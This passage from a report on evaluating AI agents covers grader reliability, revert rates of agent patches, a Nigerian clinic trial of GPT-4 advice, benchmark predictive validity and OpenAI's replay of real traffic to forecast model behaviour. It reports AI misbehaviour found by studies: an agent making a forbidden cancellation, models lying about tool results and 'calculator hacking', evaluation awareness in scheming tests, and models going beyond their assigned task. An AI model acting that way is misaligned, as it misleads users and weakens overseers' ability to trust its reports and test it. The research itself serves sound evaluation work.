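The choice of grader also affects forecasts based on time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. METR thinks the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed developers down in its early 2025 trial.

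### What happens after acceptance

Merged code can still turn out badly. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged patches in public projects for 90 days. Developers reverted, or undid, 11.5% of the human patches, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

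This doesn't contradict METR's result, because Kraishan compares only patches that had passed review. The projects merged 43% of Copilot's patches and 76% of the human ones, but reverted similar shares of what they merged. Reviewers may have kept out the worst of Copilot's work, but reviewing takes time that a revert rate doesn't measure, and Copilot's patches averaged 3.6 human reviews each. People also choose which jobs to give to which agent, so Codex's low rate may partly reflect easier jobs. The patches date from December 2024 to July 2025, and all of these products have changed since.

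A low revert rate may also mean that nobody has noticed a fault. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine produced no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of the 28 fixes that came with tests, the agents' tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

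Coding agents often write weak tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained only weak explicit checks or none. A company that accepts an agent's patch because the agent's own tests pass is therefore relying on weak evidence that the patch works. One simple remedy, used in FrontierCode, is to run the agent's tests on the original faulty code and require them to fail.

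### Advice that health workers liked

Whether acceptance is good evidence depends on what the person accepting the work can see. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges of the same work at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined each patient and wrote a care plan. GPT-4 commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. GPT-4 only gave advice, so it was not an agent, but the choice of outcome would be the same for an agent that drafts refund decisions for staff.

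The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The clinic doctors, however, found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The revised plans omitted medicines slightly less often, but the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose by about a quarter.

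Laboratory results were no more encouraging. The researchers tested for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection in patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered the test. The advice led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. It also led them to add 42 tests for the other two conditions, but only two of those tests were positive. The added anaemia tests were positive less often than tests of everyone eligible.

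Three senior academic doctors, who read the notes but never met the patients, were much more favourable. In a selected group of 59 patients, the share of plans in which they found errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. The clinic doctors found a drop of 3.6 points for the same patients, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, where the academics expected more benefit from the additional treatment. The academics had more training and may have been right, but the clinic doctors had spoken to the patients and may have known that the patients were unlikely to follow the advice. The laboratory tests can't settle this because they don't measure blood pressure.

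The health workers weren't good at picking out the useful suggestions either. About 53% of the model's suggestions would have brought a plan closer to the clinic doctor's, compared with 58% of the suggestions they followed. They were judging advice on matters where they needed help, whereas a SWE-bench maintainer who rejects a patch knows the code better than most people.

The trial has weaknesses. During the opening weeks, a software fault always showed clinic doctors the original plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues left those 169 visits out of the ratings. The doctors could also guess somewhat better than chance which plan had been written with help. No patient was treated according to a health worker's plan, so even the laboratory results measure the quality of decisions, not patients' health.

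*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* uses the trial to illustrate an assumption that no benchmark alone can test. Knowing whether approval is a good surrogate for the result requires measuring both. The refund agent's customer ratings have a similar problem, because a customer who is refunded too much will probably rate the agent highly.

### Graders that miss failures

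Choosing the right outcome to measure is of little use if the grader records it wrongly. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer service conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and graded each one in several ways. The benchmark's own grader compares the final database with an answer key. Companies with live agents have no answer key, so they often use another model to judge the transcript.

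When Im's model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the same conversations twice, its results matched 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 92.3% of those that the benchmark failed. In one of these, the agent cancelled a flight booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow anyone to cancel it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

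To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand. In 11, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge had passed all 11. Giving the judge the policy made no difference. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11. When Im gave that model the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations the agent had handled correctly.

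A simple rule that uses no model also caught all 11. The rule compares whether the request called for a change with whether the database changed. It can't detect whether a change was the right one, and it missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the agent's decision to change or not change the database was wrong. It would still be an easy first check for a shop, which would only need to list the types of request that should lead to a payment and compare that list with its records.

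Ordinary software faults can distort scores just as badly. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) found that τ-bench's scoring function resets the database to work out the correct answer and never restores it. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which doesn't read the database again, but Chen's harness graded each run afterwards and so compared the correct answer with itself. When Chen replayed the 4,320 runs on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5% and a different agent came first.

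Two of Chen's checks would suit almost any grader: an agent that does nothing must fail a task that requires action, and the official solution must pass. These checks won't find every fault. When OpenAI had engineers and agents audit SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers identified tests that accept incomplete work as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. An automated audit may therefore miss some of the errors that make scores too high.

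### Reliability over repeated runs

An average success rate also doesn't measure how dependable an agent is. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has only a 43% chance of succeeding on eight independent runs in a row.

Repeating each request eight times gives more information, because the result depends on how the failures are spread across requests. If every request has a 90% chance of success, the agent will get 43% of them right all eight times. If it always succeeds on half of the requests and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, the average is still 90%, but it will get 58% right all eight times. If it always fails the same tenth and never fails the rest, the figure is 90%. This last agent is the easiest to manage if the shop can recognise the requests it fails and send them to staff.

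A single run of each task can't distinguish these cases. Im ran one agent twice on the same 50 airline tasks, with a change to the harness between runs that should have had no effect. The agent passed 18 tasks (36%) in each run, but only 11 tasks in both. A developer who saw only one run would have misjudged many of the tasks.

Some benchmarks now report this variation. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a set of 34 long programming and research tasks. Each model attempts every task five times, and the best and worst results are published beside the average. Five successes are still weak evidence of high reliability, because an agent with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding on all five attempts.

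### The cost of better outcomes

Developers have good reasons to prefer tests. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in all, while a test suite can be rerun with almost no effort. Experts also disagree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, and Im and the second labeller at first disagreed on at least one aspect of 62 of their 120 conversations. A developer who waits 90 days to count reverts may also have replaced the model by then.

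However, direct measures can be cheap. The extra tests in the Nigerian clinics cost about 50 cents each, far less than an hour of a senior doctor's time.

Subjectivity is easier to handle when reviewers judge human work under the same conditions. Without its 47 human patches, METR would have reported a gap of 35 points instead of 24 and blamed the agents for reviewer disagreements that affect human code too. A baseline can't correct for a prejudice against AI, though, so reviewers shouldn't know who did the work. Blinding is often imperfect, so Abaluck and colleagues asked the doctors to guess which plan was assisted. The doctors tended to favour the plan they believed was assisted, but adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results. The researchers also randomised the order of the plans, which mattered because doctors were harsher on the plan they read first.

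Cost is easier to control if experts check only a sample. Suppose a model judge passes 90% of 2,000 refund conversations. Experts review 150 randomly chosen passes and find that 20% should have failed. They also review 50 randomly chosen failures and find that 30% should have passed. The corrected success rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Reviewing 200 random conversations without a judge would give nearly the same margin, so a judge this inaccurate adds little. If only 5% of its verdicts were wrong, the margin would be about 3 points with the judge and 5 without it.

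The correction holds only for the agent and judge that the staff checked. If a developer trains the agent's next version to score well with the judge, more of its passes may be wrong, and the shop has to draw a new sample.

For outcomes that take months to appear, the shop could start using the agent based on audits of its decisions, then compare those decisions with disputed payments and repeat complaints over the next three months. The FDA does something similar with some drugs for serious diseases. It lets them reach patients early based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, and researchers then collect more data to find out whether the drugs provide that benefit.

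## Which benchmark designs predict performance in use

A benchmark can help a shop choose an agent before installing it and auditing its decisions if the benchmark has predictive validity, meaning that its scores forecast results later measured in the field. Caban treats predictive validity as one kind of criterion validity, which is agreement between a score and an outside standard. In the other kind, concurrent validity, researchers collect the score and the standard at about the same time. The comparisons available for agents are mostly concurrent, and their standard is more often an expert's grade than a field result.

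### Level, ranking and change

A benchmark can predict how well an agent will perform in deployment, how several agents will rank, or how performance will change from one version of an agent to the next. It can predict one of these without predicting the others. As an example with invented numbers, suppose four refund agents take two benchmarks, and each then handles a large random sample of a shop's requests.

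| Agent | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Correct refunds in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 50% | 62% |
| B | 88% | 54% | 58% |
| C | 84% | 58% | 54% |
| D | 80% | 62% | 50% |

Benchmark X scores every agent 30 points higher than it performs in deployment, so the agents' order and the gaps between them are still correct. Benchmark Y matches the agents' average performance in deployment, 56%, but ranks them in reverse order.

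Benchmark X is enough if the shop has already decided to use an agent and only needs to choose which one. But if the shop is still deciding whether to replace software that gets 70% of refunds right, relying on the same benchmark will lead it to install an agent that does worse than its current software.

An ordinary correlation can't reveal this problem because it ignores constant differences. The correlation between Benchmark X and the shop's results is 1. Caban uses a form of the intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement, which is only 0.06 for these numbers. A validation study should therefore report the error in points as well as any correlation.

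The shop could easily correct a constant error by measuring one agent on the shop's requests and subtracting the 30-point difference from the other three agents' scores. But it can't know that the error is constant until it has measured several agents.

Suppose the developer updates agent A, and its score on Benchmark X rises from 92% to 95% while its success rate in the shop falls from 62% to 59%. Agent A is still the best of the four on both measures, so the benchmark ranks the agents as accurately as before. But a shop that installed the update because of the higher score would get worse results on its refunds.

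Tidy tasks and lenient graders raise every agent's score, so they mainly distort forecasts of the level of performance. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Rankings become less reliable when a fault affects some agents more than others, for instance because one model has memorised answers or works badly in the benchmark's harness. Kirgis and colleagues warn that trivial changes to a benchmark's set-up can easily reverse a reported result. Forecasts of the change between versions go wrong when the developer has trained only the newer one on tasks like those in the test.

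Kirgis and colleagues also distinguish between inferring capability from a benchmark score and inferring usefulness from capability. An organization deploying an agent has to know which inference failed before it can correct its forecast of the agent's performance. A better grader won't help if the agent has the skill but can't apply it to unclear requests. Comparing the agent's logs from the benchmark and from deployment may reveal where the failures differ.

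### How medicine validates a surrogate

As the trial of drugs for extra heartbeats showed, a surrogate can predict outcomes in individual patients and still mislead doctors about treatments.

To guard against this, medical statisticians compare whole trials. For each one, they record the treatment's effect on the surrogate, such as the average fall in blood pressure, and its effect on the real outcome, such as the reduction in strokes. They then fit a line to the results of many trials:

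effect on the outcome = *a* + *b* × effect on the surrogate

If the trials lie close to the line relating the two effects, a new drug's effect on blood pressure (the surrogate) predicts its effect on strokes (the outcome) well. The usual measure of closeness is *R*², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. Statisticians can also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let them predict some benefit on the outcome with confidence.

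For agents, the equivalent of a trial is a company randomly assigning its requests to two agents, or to the old and new versions of one agent. The difference between the two agents' or versions' benchmark scores is the effect on the surrogate, and the difference between their success rates in deployment is the effect on the outcome.

Suppose researchers collect 30 such comparisons and find that each extra benchmark point goes with half a point in the field, and that a new prediction has a margin of error of 4 points. An agent that leads by 2 points on the benchmark should do 1 point better in the field, but the result could range from 3 points worse to 5 points better. A buyer could be confident of some improvement only if the benchmark lead were more than 8 points.

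This method tests how well a benchmark predicts rankings and changes in performance, but not the level of performance, because a constant error cancels out when researchers subtract one score from another. Benchmark X would pass with an *R*² of 1. To test the level, researchers have to compare the scores themselves with the field results.

### Obstacles to validating agent benchmarks

Few agents have both a benchmark score and a published field result, whereas statisticians may have dozens of trials of similar drugs to compare. With so few agents, even a high correlation between benchmark scores and field results is unreliable. If six agents show a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.98. A benchmark that ranked four agents at random would match their order in the field one time in 24.

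Buyers also tend to choose among the leading agents, whose scores are close together. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 private workflow tasks in simulated business applications. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.5%, a difference of less than one task. Even a benchmark that predicts field results well overall may be little help with such a choice. If its scores correlate at 0.9 with field results among agents of all qualities, the correlation would be only about 0.46 within a group whose scores have a quarter of the spread, assuming equal scatter around the regression line.

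The relationship between benchmark scores and performance in use can also break down after researchers have validated it. A drug that lowers blood pressure by a new mechanism may not prevent strokes as well as older drugs. Likewise, once developers train on a benchmark's type of task, an extra point may predict a smaller improvement in use than it did when researchers validated the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues note that keeping the test tasks secret doesn't fully prevent this, since training tasks may closely resemble them.

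Benchmarks don't last long. Kapoor and colleagues list five popular ones, including SWE-bench and τ-bench, that had successors within two years. Researchers who wait for field results may therefore validate a benchmark that buyers have stopped using.

Most field results belong to companies that have little reason to publish them. OpenAI, which forecasts a model's behaviour by replaying past conversations, can check its forecasts against its own traffic, but outside researchers can't. Vendors may also be more willing to publish when a high benchmark score was followed by good results in deployment, which would make benchmarks look more predictive than they are.

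### Two models that tied on an index

The research group Epoch AI has published one of the closest comparisons so far, though it compares benchmark results with hand-graded work, not with performance in deployment. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% on hand-graded tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

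Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of tests, in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

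Eleven tasks is a very small sample. If the November round had a similar number, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 17 points, as large as the gap itself. The number of graders also matters, because one person's taste in charts can affect the result when few people do the grading. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) doesn't give the number of graders in its summary of the October round.

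The gap also depends on which outcome a buyer cares about. Each percentage is the share of rubric items that a model's work satisfied, and Epoch AI would hand a task over only at 100%. In November, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra therefore tied at zero by that measure, and the index correctly placed them level. The 17 points matter more to an organisation whose staff will finish the agent's drafts.

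Even those staff can't assume that a draft that scores 82% has only 18% of the work left. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An error like that can ruin a report that satisfies most of the rubric.

Task selection partly explains why there were no complete successes. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the evaluation focused on their remaining weaknesses, but makes it a poor estimate of how much of Epoch AI's work agents can do. The results also depend on the standard for success. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI expects of a contractor,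 but not as well as it expects of an employee.

The removed task is also a small example of successful prediction, because an agent met the standard in a test and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. But Epoch AI both set the standard and decided to automate the step, so this is weak evidence about whether its grades would predict what other employers do.

The two rounds also allow a rough test of whether the index predicts changes in task performance. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 3 points on the index, while both scored 65% on Epoch AI's tasks. By November, Fable 5.2 had drawn roughly level on the index and moved 17 points ahead on the tasks. If the tasks and grading stayed comparable, Fable's relative gain of about 3 points on the index was a correct sign of which model had improved more, but a poor guide to the size of the improvement on this kind of work.

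A single index can also hide differences between fields. In another snapshot of the same index, reported in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher than Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points lower on software engineering. A company choosing a coding agent by the overall score would have picked the wrong model, assuming the software benchmarks predict performance on the company's own work.

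Another broad evaluation from November reversed the order that Epoch AI's graders had found. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 14 specialised data partners. The researchers chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Both rankings may be correct for the work they cover, but neither evaluation covers refunds.

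### Office work, shops and code

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. The researcher who wrote it gave agents three tasks from his own job: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. None produced work he would use. After about forty comments, the article the agent wrote still had so many small faults that he preferred to start again.

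These results suggest that GDPval scores overstated how well models would perform on his work, but the comparison is imprecise because he gave the article to Claude Opus 4.5 and the publishing task to browser agents, rather than to the model that had reached parity. Three tasks are also too few to establish a success rate, and the agents are now ten months old. The muted economic effects are even weaker evidence, since companies can take years to reorganise their work around a tool that works well.

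A shop offers a more direct test because it has a clear outcome, profit. The office shop that Claude ran for Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, had real customers, stock and money. The obvious benchmark to compare it with is a simulated vending business, in which software replaces the customers and suppliers. For a fair comparison, the same model would have to run both businesses in the same harness, with similar stock and prices.

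Even a well-matched pair would test only whether the benchmark predicts one agent's level of performance. To test whether it ranks agents correctly, researchers would need several agents in comparable shops, or one shop where the agent was chosen at random each week. They would also have to decide which customers to simulate, because people like the journalists who set out to make the shop fail will be missing from a simulation unless its designer adds them.

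For coding agents, the maintainer study comes closest to a matched comparison, but it covers only five models, too few to test the ranking firmly. Kraishan's data on merged patches are closer to real use because they record how often developers later undid each agent's work.

Comparing Kraishan's figures with benchmark scores would not be enough to validate the benchmarks. People gave the agents different jobs. Products such as Copilot and Cursor can also run different models at different times, so they have no single benchmark score. A project could avoid both problems by recording the model and harness behind every patch and assigning suitable issues to the agents at random. It could then compare each agent's benchmark score with the share of its assigned issues that ended in a patch the project kept.

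The comparisons between simulated and real customers on τ-bench each used only one agent, so they can't show whether several agents would rank in the same order with real customers as with simulated ones.

### How the designs compare

In the table below, a forecast counts as tested if someone has published a comparison of the evaluation's results with an outcome closer to ordinary use. Most of these outcomes still don't measure lasting benefit in the field.

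| Design | Level | Ranking | Change between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static suites, such as SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench | Tested: about 24 points above maintainers' verdicts, and up to 14 points higher with simulated customers than with people | Barely tested: five coding models, and two models that tied on an index of benchmarks | Tested on a few coding models, without a clear result |
| Hidden or fresh tasks, such as AutomationBench-AA | Untested | Untested | Untested |
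| Expert-graded real work, such as Epoch AI's tasks and the Remote Labor Index | Tested on one task, chart-making, which Epoch AI now partly automates | Untested | Untested |
| Live-setting tasks, such as the App Store run | Untested: one or a few runs can't establish a usual success rate | Untested, with too few runs to separate similar agents | Untested, and the setting may change between runs |

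Static suites have the most evidence behind them, partly because researchers have had more time to check them. They poorly predict the level of performance in use, but this doesn't show that a newer design would do better.

Hidden tasks prevent an agent from looking up or memorising the exact answers, which should make rankings fairer, but hiding tasks doesn't make them more realistic. AutomationBench-AA also improves how success is measured, because its main score counts only objectives that a model completes without breaking a guardrail. But its 40 applications are simulated, and a company's real systems may fail in ways the simulation doesn't include.

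New tasks can also help researchers judge how much a score depends on memory. Mantell and Stewart describe tests on the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and a sequel released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so these figures can't isolate the effect of familiarity, but they make it unlikely that the model relied on memory alone.

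Expert graders catch faults that automated tests miss, but a benchmark gets this benefit only if experts do the grading. GDPval was designed for expert graders, yet Kapoor and colleagues observe that people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model. The Center for AI Safety cites OpenAI's finding that an automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Even if expert grades were shown to predict performance in deployment, automated grades on the same tasks might not.

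Live-setting tasks most closely resemble real deployment, but their results are the hardest to compare. Kapoor and colleagues caution that differences between runs of one agent can exceed the differences between agents. Repeating the runs is expensive. One experiment in which agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000. If researchers repeat the same task a year later with a newer agent, the internet may by then contain an account of how the first agent solved it.

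A company that updates its agent often can collect some of the missing evidence. It could score every version on the same benchmark, randomly assign live requests to the old and new versions, and audit the results. Detecting a 4-point difference between versions that get about 80% of requests right would take roughly 1,600 audited requests per version. The company should sometimes include a version whose score has stayed the same or fallen slightly, provided it is safe to use, because otherwise it will never learn whether the versions it rejected would have done better.

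## Replaying real traffic to forecast behaviour before release

In deployment simulation, a developer takes the openings of real past conversations or tasks, has a new model continue them, and uses the results to forecast how the model will behave after release. The method uses real tasks because an agent may recognise invented benchmark tasks as tests.

Most of the published evidence comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared forecasts from replayed traffic with how ChatGPT's models behaved after release. The forecasts covered how often a model would misbehave, not how often it would succeed at a task. The results apply only partly to agents, because ChatGPT's users ask for far less agent work than users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has also replayed Codex tasks, which are harder to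 reproduce.

### The five steps

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form, read the answer and asked a follow-up question. To forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave, the developer keeps the conversation up to the follow-up question, discards GPT-5.2's reply to it, and has GPT-5.4 write that reply instead. The full procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
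2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't tracking yet.
4. The developer adds any important new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and records how often the grader flags a reply. Those rates are the forecasts.
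5. After release, the same grader reads a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the developer compares the two sets of rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so nobody sees how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The last step checks only how well replay predicts the grader's verdicts, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If the grader misses half of all lies, it will miss them both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

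### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and excluded business customers, people who hadn't agreed to this use of their data, and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the four releases provide three sets of forecasts. Each set covers 20 categories, of which eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and most of the rest concern dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned.

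Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of deliberately hard prompts taken from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as under the previous model.

Replay usually predicted correctly whether a problem would grow or shrink. Among the categories that the hard prompts also cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay got the direction right in 12 of these cases and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to any prompt, so the test could not predict a change. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7, a difference that could easily be chance. When small changes count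 too, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of how common each problem would be were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times more common than others, so even a crude forecast can correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

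On the study's main statistical test, replay did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), mostly because of a few categories.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
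| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but its forecast for invented facts was much too low. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Replay underestimated this behaviour 21-fold, so a developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was getting worse.

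Williams and colleagues emphasise that replay did better in the categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of those 11 categories, compared with 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. The comparison also favours replay, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of those 11 categories.

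The order of events also weakens the evidence. OpenAI filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in a public registry on March 6, before release. It replaced them with forecasts from an improved procedure on April 20, after release but a day before the researchers first looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either simpler method. The April forecasts clearly beat the estimates from the hard prompts, but the researchers then found an error in how they had calculated those estimates. Correcting it left a narrow lead (p = 0.047), which they don't count as confirmation because they had already seen the results.

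There has been little new misbehaviour for the audit to find so far. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in this traffic. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a replay of that release and it found the behaviour, so it would have given a warning. But finding one fairly common behaviour in hindsight is weak evidence that the audit would catch the next one. For GPT-5.4 they found nothing new, and concluded that no new kind occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in a sample of 700,000.

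### Environment and traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people start using the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by first replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The openings and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in behaviour rates, apart from chance, came from the replay environment. They then isolated the effect of traffic by comparing that replay with GPT-5.4's replies to the openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, since only the traffic differed between the two.

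The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from the software the live product uses. OpenAI has since corrected this.

That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, still called the procedure experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. By July, replaying GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 itself gave results that were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). These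 figures measure how faithfully replay reproduces the behaviour of a model already in use, so forecasts for a new model could be further off.

In making these improvements, OpenAI changed the procedure so much that it could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the model's behaviour after release. It therefore could not complete the fifth step, which is meant to check the forecasts' accuracy, at the first release after the study. OpenAI says it will prioritise making such checks possible in future.

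OpenAI now also replays the old model alongside the new one and uses the difference between the two replays to forecast the change in behaviour. This removes errors that affect both models equally, but not errors that mainly affect the new one. Such an error might occur if only the new model relies heavily on a tool that the replay reproduces badly.

A forecast also depends on which traffic is replayed. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. They had sampled traffic from a long period and now think the most recent traffic may be a better guide. For example, a shop that used July conversations to forecast January refunds would miss the increase after Christmas.

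### Recognising a test and acting on it

Replay should reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the conversations begin with messages from real users. To check, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For six groups of traditional evaluations, including SWE-bench, the rate was between 98.9% and 100%.

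The detector easily spotted the traditional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The detector shows what a model can work out when asked, but not that GPT-5.2 considered during the test whether it was being evaluated, or that the answer would have changed its behaviour. The detector recognised every SWE-bench run as an evaluation, but the model's written reasoning in those runs never mentioned that somebody might be testing its alignment. Such remarks appeared in 27% of runs in tests for scheming (covert action against the wishes of the people in charge), compared with about 0.02% of real conversations and 0.01% of replayed ones.

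A model that mentions being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Williams and colleagues had another model read the reasoning and rate how much thoughts about being tested had influenced each decision. The ratings were much higher in the scheming tests than in real traffic, but they are based only on what the model wrote. A better test would be to give the model the same task with and without the signs that it is a test, and compare what it does.

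*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model might take more care because it expects to be graded, or less because it thinks nothing around it is real. The UK AI Security Institute, in its contribution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), notes that in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their assigned task.

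One limitation of the close match between real and replayed chats is that GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't read like its own.

### Why agents are hard to replay

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation, which the developer has saved, but an agent's next step also depends on the state of the systems it uses, which changes over time. For example, a shop might replay a refund request from March with a new model. The parcel was in transit then, but it has since arrived and the customer has been refunded. If the new agent looks up the order today, it will see a different case from the one the old agent handled. If it can use the live payment system, it may refund her again.

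A coding agent can make hundreds of such tool calls in one task. Rebuilding everything it touched may be impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI instead uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent sends a command, the simulator generates the response that the real system would probably have returned.

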